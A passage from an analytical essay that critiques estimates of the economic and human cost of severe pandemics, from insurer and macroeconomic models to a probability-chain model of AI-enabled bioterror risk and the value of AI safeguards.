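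Posner's rule also makes the value of a life depend on the probability of the disaster, which Stix and colleagues do not give. In the forecasts mentioned earlier, the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than a tenth of humanity is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000 a year. A pandemic that killed a quarter of humanity and began with an AI system outside human control would be less likely than that. But Posner's $50,000 would apply only if the pandemic were at least 100 times less likely than even the lower forecast, which means a chance of at most 1 in a million a year. On Posner's terms, the $120 trillion figure is therefore valid only if the expected cost is at most $120 trillion ÷ 1 million, or $120 million a year, which is the most the whole world should pay to eliminate the risk.

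A smaller problem is that Stix and colleagues also adjusted their $1.4 billion threshold for inflation but not the $50,000 figure from 2004. US prices have risen by roughly 70% since then, which would raise the 2004 figure to about $85,000.

### How the result moves

At $50,000 per death, each additional 1% of the world's population killed adds 80 million deaths and $4 trillion to the loss. Any of the tolls below could count as a "significant number of people":

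| Deaths | Share of 8 billion | Loss at $50,000 per death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01% | $0.05 trillion |
| 50 million (the toll of the 1918 influenza) | 0.6% | $2.5 trillion |
| 800 million | 10% | $40 trillion |
| 2 billion | 25% | $100 trillion |
| 2.8 billion | 35% | $140 trillion |
| 4.8 billion | 60% | $240 trillion |

The highest figure is 4,800 times the lowest. In the second row, a repeat of the 1918 death toll would cost about a sixth of the $14.4 trillion assigned to a repeat of COVID-19, even though COVID-19 killed fewer people.

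Stix and colleagues give a range of $100 trillion to $140 trillion around their central figure, which might look like a statement of how uncertain they are. They say that the error bars on their graph are 50% confidence intervals calculated with the t-distribution, a standard tool for small samples. For the larger pandemic, the calculation goes like this:

- average of the two results = $120 trillion
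- standard error = half the gap between them = $20 trillion
- multiplier for a 50% interval with two observations = 1
- interval = $120 trillion ± $20 trillion

The interval's endpoints are the two input numbers, as they would be for any pair. At the more usual 95% level, the multiplier is 12.7 and the interval would run from minus $134 trillion to $374 trillion, which includes the possibility of a net gain from the pandemic.

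The formula assumes that the observations are independent random measurements of one true value, but Stix and colleagues chose both death rates. If they had chosen 29% and 31%, the interval would have narrowed to between $116 trillion and $124 trillion without adding any information about pandemics. The range also leaves out uncertainty about the $50,000 and the choice of the Black Death. For the smaller pandemic, the range of $13.8 trillion to $15 trillion reflects disagreement over what COVID-19 cost, not the much bigger uncertainty about whether the imagined pandemic would resemble COVID-19.

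Multiplying deaths by a price also leaves out what happens to the survivors' economy. Stix and colleagues put world output at $111.3 trillion in 2025, or about $13,900 per person, so $50,000 is about 3.6 years of average output. That looks too low to cover even the victims' lost income. If a pandemic killed 30% of humanity and output fell by the same proportion, the shortfall would be about $33 trillion in the first year and would pass $120 trillion within four years. Output could fall by more than 30% if survivors stayed at home or trade broke down, or by less if they took over the most productive land and machinery. Finding out which would require an economic model. The $14.4 trillion figure is based on the economic damage of a real pandemic, but Stix and colleagues did not adapt that damage to the scenario.

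### Severity without a probability

The $120 trillion has no probability attached, so a government cannot convert it into an expected yearly loss and compare that with the yearly cost of protection, as *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner, 2006) recommends for tsunamis. Suppose a safeguard cost $1 billion a year and removed the risk completely. It would be well worth the money at a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, when the expected loss is $120 billion a year, but not at 1 in a million, when the expected loss is $120 million.

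Posner's division of spending by loss is one way around the problem, because it requires only a judgement about whether the true probability is above or below a certain level. He estimated that the US government spent $2 billion a year on preventing a bioterrorist attack, which implied a yearly probability of 1 in 500,000 for his case of a $1,000 trillion loss. He thought the true probability was much higher and concluded that the country was spending too little. Reason objected that he had left out intelligence work, military operations and general medical research, which also protect against such an attack. It guessed that including them would raise the implied probability to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Parson adds that the calculation ignores whether spending works. If no available measure can reduce a risk, nothing should be spent on reducing it, however large the loss would be.

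### Using the figures to rank scenarios

Stix and colleagues can reply that they wanted the estimates for comparing scenarios and sorting them into degrees of loss of control, not for setting a budget. They left out some scenarios that were too uncertain for a single figure to mean much. Given that policy, it is surprising that they gave a figure for "a significant number of people".

The reply works fairly well for the lower boundary of their classification, because the smaller pandemic could cost 10,000 times less than they estimate and still be above the $1.4 billion line. It works less well for the upper boundary. With 2.4 billion deaths, the larger pandemic crosses the $550 trillion line if each death is valued above about $230,000, far below the $2 million Posner used for an asteroid strike with fewer deaths. A pandemic with 5.6 billion survivors would then fall on the same side of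 the line as human extinction.

The figures are weak evidence of which pandemic is worse. Stix and colleagues compared one to the Black Death and the other to COVID-19, and swapping the comparisons would have reversed the ranking. Nothing in the original passages suggests that one event is worse than the other, and "a significant number" of deaths and a world in "chaos" could easily describe the same pandemic.

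## Modelling lost economic output

Macroeconomists start with the survivors' economy, which Stix and colleagues left out. They estimate how much less the world would produce in a pandemic, using effects observed in real outbreaks. Workers fall ill or die, and others stay at home to care for the sick. Consumers avoid shops and aeroplanes, factories run out of parts, and governments close schools and borders and spend money on treatment and support. These effects appear in economic data, so the approach has a firmer basis than an analogy with the Black Death, at least for pandemics that resemble recent ones.

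Health economists have traditionally estimated the cost of a disease by adding up patients' lost earnings, carers' time and medical bills. McKibbin and Fernando (2020), in *The Global Macroeconomic Impacts of COVID-19*, argue that this underestimates the cost of a very contagious disease for which there is no vaccine. Much of that cost comes from people who never catch it. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), in *Pandemic risk*, cite World Bank work which found that a pandemic as severe as that of 1918 might cut global GDP by about 5%, with efforts to avoid infection accounting for about 60% of the fall.

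### From sick workers to lost GDP

Economists often describe output with a production function such as:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is hours worked, and A is everything else that affects productivity. The exponent 0.6 is roughly the share of income that goes to workers. It means a 1% fall in hours lowers output by about 0.6%.

Suppose that 30% of workers fall ill during a year of 50 working weeks. Each of them misses two weeks, and somebody else misses one week to care for them. One in 100 of the sick workers dies, on average halfway through the year. Then:

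- hours lost to illness = 30% × 2/50 = 1.2%
- hours lost to caring = 30% × 1/50 = 0.6%
- hours lost to death = 30% × 1% × 1/2 = 0.15%
- total fall in hours = 1.95%
- fall in GDP = 1 − (1 − 0.0195)^0.6 = 1.2%

That is a loss of $1.3 trillion from world output of $111.3 trillion. Deaths account for less than a tenth of the lost hours. If avoidance made up 60% of the total, as in the World Bank's estimate, the full loss would be about 2.9% of GDP, or $3.3 trillion.

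### A shock to the whole economy

The production function leaves out trade, prices, unemployment and government policy. Models of the whole economy include them. McKibbin and Fernando used one called G-Cubed, which covers 24 countries and regions with six industries in each. Wages adjust slowly, so people can lose their jobs. Central banks set interest rates by a rule, and budget deficits add to government debt. The two economists dated their paper 29 February 2020, when experts were still debating whether COVID-19 would become a pandemic. They proceeded as follows:

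1. They assumed an attack rate (the share of the population that becomes infected) and a case-fatality rate (the share of those infected who die) for China. Across seven scenarios, the attack rate ranged from 1% to 30% and the case-fatality rate from 2% to 3%.
2. They adjusted the Chinese figures for other countries with an index of vulnerability, which combines urban density, openness to tourism, health spending and readiness for epidemics.
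3. They converted the results into five economic shocks: fewer hours of work, higher business costs (including broken supply chains), lower consumer demand, a higher return demanded by investors in exposed companies, and a similar increase for exposed countries.
4. They solved the model with the shocks and compared GDP with a forecast that had no virus in it.

In the fourth scenario modelled by McKibbin and colleagues, a mild pandemic reaches every country once. Brookings' *What are the possible economic effects of COVID-19 on the world economy*, an interview with McKibbin, puts the loss at $2.3 trillion in 2020, or 2% of world GDP. A media release from the Australian National University gives a loss of $2.4 trillion and more than 15 million deaths for the low-severity case, and a loss of up to $9 trillion for the worst case.

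Output losses grow much more slowly than deaths. McKibbin and Fernando cite a 2005 US Congressional Budget Office study that modelled a mild and a severe influenza pandemic. The assumed attack and fatality rates imply that the severe pandemic kills 37 times as many Americans, but it reduces GDP by only about three times as much (5% against 1.5%). Scaling up the mild pandemic's loss in proportion to deaths would predict a loss of more than half of GDP.

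The vulnerability index is probably the weakest part of the method. In the fourth scenario it gave the United States a death rate of 0.07%, against 0.2% for China. The United States has since recorded more than 1 million COVID-19 deaths, about 0.3% of its population, though over several years rather than one. McKibbin told Brookings that he would have preferred to estimate the index from past outbreaks, but there had been too few, so he used what he called "an informed guess".

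Public spending on the response also adds to government debt. G-Cubed tracks that debt, but a figure for one year's GDP does not include it.

### Households that respond to the disease

McKibbin and Fernando fixed the size of the epidemic before they calculated its economic effects. In reality the two depend on each other, because people who stay at home to avoid infection also slow the spread. Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt (2020), in *The Macroeconomics of Epidemics*, put both into one model. They started from the standard SIR model, which divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered. In each period, T people become infected:

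T = π₁(S × Cₛ)(I × Cᵢ) + π₂(S × Nₛ)(I × Nᵢ) + π₃(S × I)

S and I are the numbers of susceptible and infected people. Cₛ and Cᵢ are how much a person in each group buys, and Nₛ and Nᵢ are how many hours they work. The three terms cover infections from shopping, from work and from everything else, and the π values set how easily the disease spreads in each setting. The numbers then update:

- susceptible next period = S − T
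- infected next period = I + T − recoveries − deaths

The model assumes that households choose how much to buy and work by weighing income and enjoyment against the risk of catching the disease and dying. Their caution makes the epidemic less severe and the recession deeper. If everybody cuts their shopping by 20%, infections from shopping fall by 36%, because susceptible and infected people both shop less (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). If only susceptible people cut back, these infections fall by 20%.

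Infected people have little selfish reason to stay at home because they have already caught the disease. They therefore go out more than is good for everyone else, which gives governments a reason to restrict activity beyond what people choose. In the main version of the model, the best simple containment policy worsens the recession but saves roughly half a million American lives. *Optimal Trade-Off Between Economic Activity and Health During an Epidemic* (2020) summarises the finding as support for large-scale containment even when output falls sharply and stays down.

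*Economics and Epidemics* (2026) tests this idea against data by estimating a model of this kind for COVID-19. The standard SIR model is the special case in which people lose nothing by becoming infected. The paper finds that private caution substantially changes the course of the epidemic.

Combining estimates of deaths and lost output from different studies can mix incompatible assumptions about behaviour. A death toll from a plain SIR model assumes that people carry on as normal, while a large GDP loss from avoidance assumes that they stay at home. Taking both figures from the same run of the same model avoids this inconsistency.

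Epidemiologists summarise how contagious a disease is by R0, the number of people one case infects in a population with no infections yet. Carlos Castillo-Chavez, a mathematical biologist, argued at the National Academies workshop that R0 depends on both the pathogen's biology and people's ordinary habits, so it may be a poor guide once those habits change. People would presumably change their habits a lot in response to a very lethal pathogen. Deaths would then rise by less than the fatality rate suggests, and output would fall by more.

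### Catastrophe models

Neither kind of model gives the chance that a pandemic will happen. Insurers need that chance to set premiums, so they use catastrophe models, which simulate many possible events and the losses from each. AIR Worldwide (2016), a risk-modelling company, describes one with 500,000 simulated years and 1 million outbreaks. The steps are roughly these:

1. Simulate when and where outbreaks begin, using data such as the density of animal species that carry the pathogens.
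2. Simulate how each outbreak spreads, given travel patterns, age, access to healthcare and stocks of medicine.
3. Apply the resulting illnesses and deaths to the insurance policies that people hold.
4. Rank the results by loss, and read off how often losses exceed any given amount.

The last step produces an exceedance curve, which shows the yearly chance of losing at least a given amount. If 5,000 of the 500,000 simulated years have losses of at least $50 billion, the yearly chance of losing at least that much is 1%, and insurers call such a loss a 100-year event. The average annual loss is the total simulated loss divided by 500,000.

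AIR picked one simulated influenza pandemic at about the 1% level. It makes 2.6 billion people ill and kills nearly 23 million, but life insurers lose only $76 billion worldwide, or about $3,300 per death. The United States has 1.3% of the deaths and 44% of the life insurance losses, because Americans hold far more life insurance than most people. Insured loss is therefore a poor measure of harm. AIR expects the wider economic damage to be far greater, mainly because frightened people would change their behaviour.

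Analysts can also study a single event from such a catalogue in detail. Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies (2020) did this with an imaginary "São Paulo virus", a 1-in-100 event that it chose with the modelling firm Risk Management Solutions. The Centre calls the exercise a stress test, not a prediction.

### The Lloyd's scenario

The Centre later worked with Lloyd's, the London insurance market, on a scenario that is one of the most detailed costings of a future pandemic. Lloyd's (2024), in *Lloyd’s human pandemic scenario reveals potential global economic loss of $13.6trn*, estimates that the pandemic would reduce world GDP over five years by between $7.3 trillion and $41.7 trillion, or 1.1% to 6.4%. The average across the three severity levels, weighted by their probability, is $13.6 trillion.

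To reach these figures, the modellers graded each region by its exposure to new diseases, its healthcare and its economic resilience, then estimated the path of GDP from historical studies, COVID-19 data and expert judgement. In the Lloyd's results, GDP falls most in the first year at every level. At the lowest level, the initial shock lasts two years. At the middle level, the economy returns to its previous path by the end of the fifth year, and at the highest it struggles to return to that path.

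Lloyd's' *Human pandemic* describes the levels:

| Level | Event | Historical reference |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A local outbreak of a dangerous disease that spreads slowly | SARS and MERS |
| Severe | A global pandemic that kills less than 1% of cases | COVID-19 |
| Extreme | A global pandemic that kills more than 5% of cases | None |

Lloyd's puts the loss at its lowest level at $7.3 trillion, more than half of what economists think COVID-19 cost. That is hard to reconcile with the level's historical reference, SARS, which killed 774 people, according to AIR Worldwide. Lloyd's must have something much worse than SARS in mind, though it doesn't say so in the description.

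Lloyd's also reports an expected loss of $396 billion, which implies a probability of:

$396 billion ÷ $13.6 trillion = 2.9%

Lloyd's is inconsistent about the period this covers. It says in both its 2024 statement and the glossary of its *Research methodology* that the probabilities are for "the next five years". But the glossary also calls the expected loss the "average annual loss", which would require a yearly probability.

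Two other scenarios in the series suggest that the percentages are yearly. *Lloyd’s systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn* (2023) gives the mildest of three cyberattacks a probability of 3.32%, which Lloyd's labels "1 in 30-year", or 3.33% a year. If 3.32% were the chance over five years, the label should be about 1 in 150. CIR Magazine's *Lloyd’s tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of extreme weather events* gives 2.29% for the mildest food and water shock, labelled "1 in 50-year". That label means 2% a year, which is close to 2.29%, whereas a 2.29% chance over five years would be rarer than 1 in 200.

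History points the same way. On the five-year reading, the world would see an outbreak at one of the three levels about once in 170 years, yet SARS, MERS and COVID-19 all occurred within two decades. The 2.9% is therefore most likely a yearly probability, and the wording about five years probably refers to the period over which Lloyd's counts the losses. Lloyd's has not said this outright, so both readings are worth stating:

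| | If 2.9% is yearly | If 2.9% covers five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in one year | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Chance in five years | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Expected loss per year | $396 billion | About $79 billion |

The extreme level is the closest to an engineered pandemic, and the published figures imply an upper limit on its probability. Every level costs at least $7.3 trillion, so for the average to be $13.6 trillion, the extreme level can make up at most 18% of the total probability (6.3 ÷ 34.4). Its own probability is therefore at most about 0.5%, in whichever period applies. Lloyd's mentions the escape of a bioengineered disease that resists treatment as a worst case for laboratory research, but gives no separate cost for it.

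### The average year

Two earlier studies estimated the expected annual loss directly. El Turabi and Saynisch (2016), in *Modeling the Economic Threat of Pandemics*, did so for the Commission on a Global Health Risk Framework, an international panel that reported after the West African Ebola epidemic. The twentieth century had three influenza pandemics, so they set the yearly chance at 3%. An earlier study had put the losses from those pandemics at 0.7%, 3.1% and 4.8% of world GDP. They simulated 10,000 centuries, but simple averages give nearly the same answer:

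- average loss per pandemic = 2.9% of $74 trillion = $2.1 trillion
- expected annual loss = 3% × $2.1 trillion = $64 billion

The Commission estimates that losses will average "more than $60 billion" a year. The simulation gives a 10% chance that they will average more than $120 billion a year this century.

Fan and colleagues arrived at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income. They used an exceedance curve like the insurers', with severity *s* measured in deaths per 10,000 people:

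r(s) = [1 + m(1 − f)s]^−[1 + 1/(1 − f)]

Here *r*(*s*) is the yearly chance of a pandemic worse than *s*, *m* sets the average, and *f* sets how quickly the chance falls as severity rises. The area under the curve is the expected number of deaths per 10,000 people in a year. The chosen *f* of −2 gives the curve a fat tail, so severe pandemics account for about 0.93 deaths per 10,000 people a year and moderate ones for only 0.05. Together, these rates imply 720,000 deaths a year among 7.35 billion people.

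Nearly all of the gap between the two studies comes from the value of those deaths, which the Commission's figure leaves out. Fan and colleagues put lost income at about $80 billion a year, based on earlier research, which isn't far from the Commission's $60 billion. The other $420 billion is the value of lives, at an average of about $580,000 each. (Some of the victims' lost earnings may appear in both parts, but the income part is too small for this to change the total much.)

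The value per death is far below the $10 million that US agencies use because Fan and colleagues assign lower values where incomes are lower, and they expect 510,000 of the 720,000 deaths to be in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. They expect only 28,000 in high-income countries. Their value per death is still more than ten times Posner's $50,000.

The remaining $20 billion probably reflects differences in method. El Turabi and Saynisch counted only the first year of losses, although earlier research suggested that the effects last three or four years. They also drew the size of each loss from a normal distribution, in which a pandemic that cost more than 10% of GDP would turn up less than once in 1,000 pandemics. (The same distribution also produces a few pandemics that raise GDP, unless they discarded those draws.)

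| Estimate | Yearly chance | Output loss per event | Are deaths valued? | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Turabi and Saynisch | 3% | $2.1 trillion, first year only | No | More than $60 billion |
| Fan and colleagues | Varies with severity | Varies with severity | Yes | $500 billion, including $80 billion of lost income |
| Lloyd's, yearly reading | 2.9% | $13.6 trillion over five years | No | $396 billion |

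If the Lloyd's probability is read as yearly, it is almost the same as the Commission's, so the sixfold difference between their expected losses comes almost entirely from severity. Lloyd's counts five years of losses and wrote its scenario after COVID-19.

### What COVID-19 cost

COVID-19 offers a check on all these models, but its own cost is uncertain. Lloyd's uses an International Monetary Fund figure of $12.5 trillion up to the end of 2024. It cites a January 2022 Reuters article, which reported that the Fund expected the cost to exceed that amount. The two estimates that Stix and colleagues averaged are somewhat higher.

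The $12.5 trillion is thus a projection, made while the pandemic was still going on. At the National Academies workshop two years before COVID-19, El Turabi criticised this reliance on modelling. He compared economic models of outbreaks to snow globes that researchers shake to see what happens, and urged them to "move from a modeled world to a measured world". A study published today could use the actual GDP for every year, but it would still have to assume what GDP would have been without the virus, because nobody can observe that.

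McKibbin and Fernando's mild global scenario had more than 15 million deaths, close to the 14.9 million excess deaths that the World Health Organization later estimated for 2020 and 2021. The scenario's $2.4 trillion loss covers only 2020, while the $12.5 trillion covers five years, an average of $2.5 trillion a year. A finance ministry that treated the first-year loss as the total would have underestimated the total by a factor of about five.

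None of the estimates of COVID-19's cost includes a value for the deaths. At the $580,000 per death implied by Fan and colleagues, 14.9 million deaths would add $8.7 trillion, somewhat less than the lost output. At $10 million per death, they would add $149 trillion, more than the $120 trillion that Stix and colleagues assign to a pandemic with over 2 billion deaths.

### Applying the models to engineered pandemics

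If an engineered pandemic is no worse than COVID-19, these models should describe its economic effects fairly well. McKibbin and Fernando note that fear of an unknown and deadly virus resembles fear of terrorism, so avoidance might be stronger if people knew that the outbreak was deliberate. The models' probabilities are much less applicable to engineered pandemics. The Commission took its 3% from the record of natural influenza, and AIR bases where outbreaks begin partly on where animals carry the pathogens. Neither method estimates how often people or AI systems would start an outbreak.

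Estimates of lost output become doubtful when the death toll is very high. In McKibbin and Fernando's worst scenario, 0.9% of China's population dies. In the larger pandemic in Stix and colleagues' report, 25% to 35% of humanity dies, roughly 30 to 40 times that rate. At such levels, so many power engineers, water workers and lorry drivers might die or stay at home that essential services would stop.

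Standard models handle this badly because they usually assume that firms can replace a scarce input with something else. Suppose electricity accounts for 2% of costs and its supply halves. In a production function like the one above, with electricity added at an exponent of 0.02, output falls by only 1.4% (1 − 0.5^0.02). If nothing can replace electricity, output could fall by half. Real economies lie between these extremes, and the loss depends on how long the shortage lasts and whether suppliers can ration what is left. G-Cubed has a separate energy industry but groups all services into one industry, so it cannot model a failure of hospitals or water treatment while other services continue.

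GDP can also make a terrible event look mild. Suppose a pandemic kills 30% of people, including 30% of workers, and leaves machines and buildings intact. With the same production function:

- output = 0.7^0.6 = 81% of its earlier level, a fall of 19%
- output per survivor = 0.81 ÷ 0.7 = 115% of its earlier level, a rise of 15%

World output would be about $21 trillion a year lower, a serious loss but well within the range that economists use for wars and depressions. The average survivor would be richer, so a government that judged the event by GDP per head would record an improvement. Output figures leave out more of the total loss as pandemics become more severe. Fan and colleagues report a milder version of this pattern in earlier research, in which lost income makes up about half of the total loss in a mild pandemic and only 15% in a severe one.

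The modellers have anticipated many of these criticisms. McKibbin argues that policymakers would have less information if nobody attempted any estimates. AIR says that its 23-million-death event is not a worst case and encourages insurers to run more extreme scenarios. Fan and colleagues added the value of lives lost because output figures omit it, and found that their main results held under a range of assumptions about that value.

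El Turabi and Saynisch reply that the precise figure hardly matters. When they tried other sources for the losses and other statistical distributions, the expected annual loss stayed between $60 billion and $65 billion. They argue that any figure from $30 billion to $120 billion would justify action, and that theirs is probably too low. This is a good argument for spending more to prepare for natural pandemics, but it is less reassuring for engineered ones. Changing the statistics does little to test a model when every set of inputs describes pandemics that left essential services running. For a pandemic that killed a quarter of humanity, these models can plausibly give at most a lower bound on the lost output, and an analyst would still have to add the deaths.

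## Expected yearly losses from a chain of probabilities

The estimates so far either leave out the probability of a pandemic or base it on the record of natural disease. To judge an AI safeguard, a regulator needs to know how much AI adds to expected yearly losses, which neither kind of estimate provides. AI companies test what their systems can do in biology, but these tests don't measure how many deaths to expect.

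Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, splits the event into stages, estimates each one separately and multiplies the results. People are bad at telling a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance, but there is data on some of the stages. Statistical agencies count science graduates, for example, and researchers have estimated the deaths in past epidemics. Splitting also lets two experts whose totals differ tenfold find the stage responsible and argue about that.

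### The six parameters

The model covers one kind of event. A lone attacker, or a group of up to five people who take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation, deliberately causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The parameters are:

1. the number of people with enough money to make an attempt
2. the share of them who would be technically able
3. the share of the able whom nobody would catch or otherwise stop
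4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic
6. the deaths if it does

Righetti makes separate estimates for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. He then changes some values for a future in which AI systems have passed two thresholds. The first is that a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work by ten percentage points. The second is that a panel of judges rates attack plans made with AI help as satisfactory. In the table, an arrow marks a value that changes, and the last row is the product of the four above it.

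| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share technically able | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of the able whom nobody stops | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attempts per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

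(Righetti's own table describes the 67% and 26% as people who would be caught, but his totals make sense only if they are the people who get through.)

He gives each attempt a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, with or without AI. Therefore:

- without AI: 0.0081 attempts a year × 20% = 0.16% a year
- with AI: 0.057 attempts a year × 20% = 1.1% a year

AI thus raises the rate of capable attempts from one every 120 years to one every 18 years. The percentages are close to Righetti's 0.15% and 1.05%, which he obtained by drawing each parameter at random from a range of plausible values 100,000 times.

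AI also changes where the risk comes from. Biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of the attempts without AI and about a fifth with it, while science graduates' share rises from a fifth to 60%.

In the fourth row, Righetti doubles the share of non-biologists who would try, reasoning that people are keener to attempt something that is likely to work. Without this change, the yearly chance with AI would be about 0.7%, and nearly half of the added risk would disappear. A trial that measures people's ability with AI would not show how many more people would want to try.

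### The simulated results

Righetti simulated a third case, in which AI or other tools also help identify more dangerous pathogens. He raised the chance of an epidemic to 30% per attempt and the average toll from 2.5 million deaths to 10 million. The ranges in brackets cover the middle 90% of the simulations.

| | Without AI | Both thresholds passed | More dangerous pathogens too |
|---|---|---|---|
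| People able and not stopped | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17% to 14.6%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 52,000 (4,000 to 985,000) |
| Added loss per year | | About $100 billion | About $440 billion |

Righetti values each death at $8.75 million, a figure he took from US government guidance. At that value, the 12,000 added deaths come to $105 billion a year, which he rounded down to $100 billion. He accepts that lower values are defensible for a worldwide estimate and lists several. The lowest, $1.3 million, would make the added loss about $16 billion a year.

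His headline figure covers only deaths. He estimates that an average pandemic also causes about $570,000 of economic damage per death, which would raise the figure by 6.5%. With this damage included, the average epidemic in his model costs about $23 trillion.

### Multiplying skewed quantities

Multiplying the 1.05% yearly chance by the average toll of 2.5 million gives about 26,000 deaths a year, not 14,000. The two figures differ because the 2.5 million is a mean, while the 1.05% and the 14,000 are medians, meaning half of the simulations gave more and half gave less.

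A few enormous epidemics raise the mean death toll far above the median. Righetti's range for the toll runs from 100,000 to 10 million. If the toll follows a log-normal distribution (meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve), its median is the geometric mean of the two endpoints, √(100,000 × 10 million) = 1 million. Its mean is 2.7 million, according to his instructions to reviewers.

Suppose the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and its death toll is equally likely to be 100,000, 1 million or 10 million. The nine equally likely combinations give between 100 and 1 million expected deaths a year, with a median of 10,000 and a mean of about 137,000.

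| | Yearly chance | Deaths | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median × median | 1% | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Mean × mean | 3.7% | 3.7 million | 137,000 |
| Median × mean | 1% | 3.7 million | 37,000 |

If the quantities are independent, multiplying their means gives the mean of the product. Multiplying the medians gives the median here because the values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The mixed product of 37,000 is neither the mean nor the median, and nor is the 26,000 in Righetti's case. Using the median toll of 1 million there instead gives 10,500 deaths a year, much nearer to his 14,000. The remaining gap probably arises because his simulated tolls are not exactly log-normal.

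Righetti calls the 14,000 "expected deaths", but it is the median of many expected values, one for each simulated set of guesses. An expected loss is by definition a mean, so a regulator who took all the guesses seriously would average these values. If the results are roughly log-normal, their range implies a mean of about four times the median, or nearly 60,000 deaths a year with AI and 8,000 without. The added loss would then be more than $400 billion a year instead of $100 billion.

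That larger figure, however, depends heavily on the top of the range, where lone attackers cause an epidemic about once every eight years, and the choice of distribution strongly affects how much weight such cases get. In his instructions to reviewers, Righetti shows that cutting off the log-normal death toll at 10 million lowers its mean from 2.7 million to 1.7 million. The median is much less sensitive to such choices, which is a good reason to report it, but it shouldn't be the only number in a cost-benefit analysis.

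### Eleven reviewers

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) reviewed a draft in March and April 2025. Righetti paid them, asked them to spend about five hours on the review, and had them estimate every parameter as well as the final results. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. Their median estimate of expected deaths was 2,000 a year without AI and 8,000 with it.

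Righetti concludes that the reviewers mostly agreed with him, which is true of the totals, given how wide all the ranges were, but less true of the part due to AI. The reviewers' medians imply 6,000 added deaths a year, half of his 12,000. The medians for the six experts among them rose from 5,000 deaths a year without AI to 7,000 with it, which implies only 2,000 added deaths, or about $18 billion a year. That is a sixth of Righetti's figure, though subtracting one median from another is crude and six people is a very small sample.

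There were differences over the parameters too:

- The median superforecaster thought that fewer people outside the sciences had the means to make an attempt, but that people in every group were more likely to try.
- Both groups thought that non-scientists were more likely to be stopped than Righetti did.
- Both groups thought that the chance of an epidemic depended on the attacker's training, whereas he used the same 20% for everyone.

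Some reviewers' ranges for the same parameter did not overlap. The typical range widened along the chain, from a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people to about 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for the number of deaths. One reviewer feared that the process would compound errors and said, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

The reviewers read Righetti's reasoning and numbers before giving their own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A larger survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, did not show its participants his estimates. He reports that their median rose from about 0.3% a year to about 2% in the closest comparable scenario, roughly twice his own figures, and suggests that the difference is partly because the survey also counted laboratory accidents.

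Ten years without such an epidemic would be almost no evidence that the yearly chance is 0.15% rather than 1.05%. A decade would pass without one 98.5% of the time at the lower figure and 90% of the time at the higher one.

### The parameters that matter most

Righetti attributes most of the uncertainty to two parameters, the share of biologists who would try and the size of the largest epidemics. His range for the share is 0.03 to 3 per million each year, a factor of 100. He used two methods to estimate how many people would try. He suspects that counting past attacks gives too high a rate, and that estimating how many people with extreme beliefs act on them gives too low a rate.

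The public record is a poor guide to how many people intend an attack because it leaves out plots that failed early. Official US records list about 0.3 incidents a year involving the poison ricin, but some specialists told Righetti that more than 10 people a year intend such an attack, over 30 times as many. Governments may be able to narrow this range with private information, but outside researchers probably can't.

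Raising two parameters together has a much larger effect than raising either alone. In the simulations without AI, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the share of science graduates who are technically able rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the share who would try each year rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. This interaction is why the doubling of willingness matters so much, and why Righetti warns that analysts who ignore such interactions may greatly underestimate the risk.

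The chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic is also hard to check. Reviewers split into two camps on whether a suitable pathogen is already known, so Righetti gave their answers little weight. He relied heavily on private conversations with experts instead, and withheld some of the detail because it was sensitive. He was surely right to withhold it, but readers have to take one of the six numbers largely on trust as a result.

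### Adding safeguards

Righetti assumed no new safeguards in all these figures so that decision-makers could see what adding them would be worth. The model represents a safeguard as a change to one or more parameters. For example, if AI companies denied help to 90% (an invented figure) of the people who would misuse it, the added deaths would fall from 12,000 a year to 1,200, a benefit of about $95 billion a year at $8.75 million per death. Faster vaccines that halved the toll of every epidemic would cut total deaths from 14,000 a year to 7,000, a benefit of $61 billion a year.

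Those benefits add up to $156 billion, more than the whole $123 billion loss, because each safeguard leaves less for the other to prevent. Once the AI companies have acted, 3,200 expected deaths a year remain, and halving them is worth $14 billion rather than $61 billion. A government that evaluated each safeguard as if it were the only one could easily buy too many.

Righetti favours targeted measures, such as using software to detect dangerous requests, removing sensitive material from training data, and restricting access to some capabilities. He compares them to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars. The 14,000 deaths a year he estimates would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but he thinks governments should weigh them against other health priorities.

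### An earlier estimate, for human extinction

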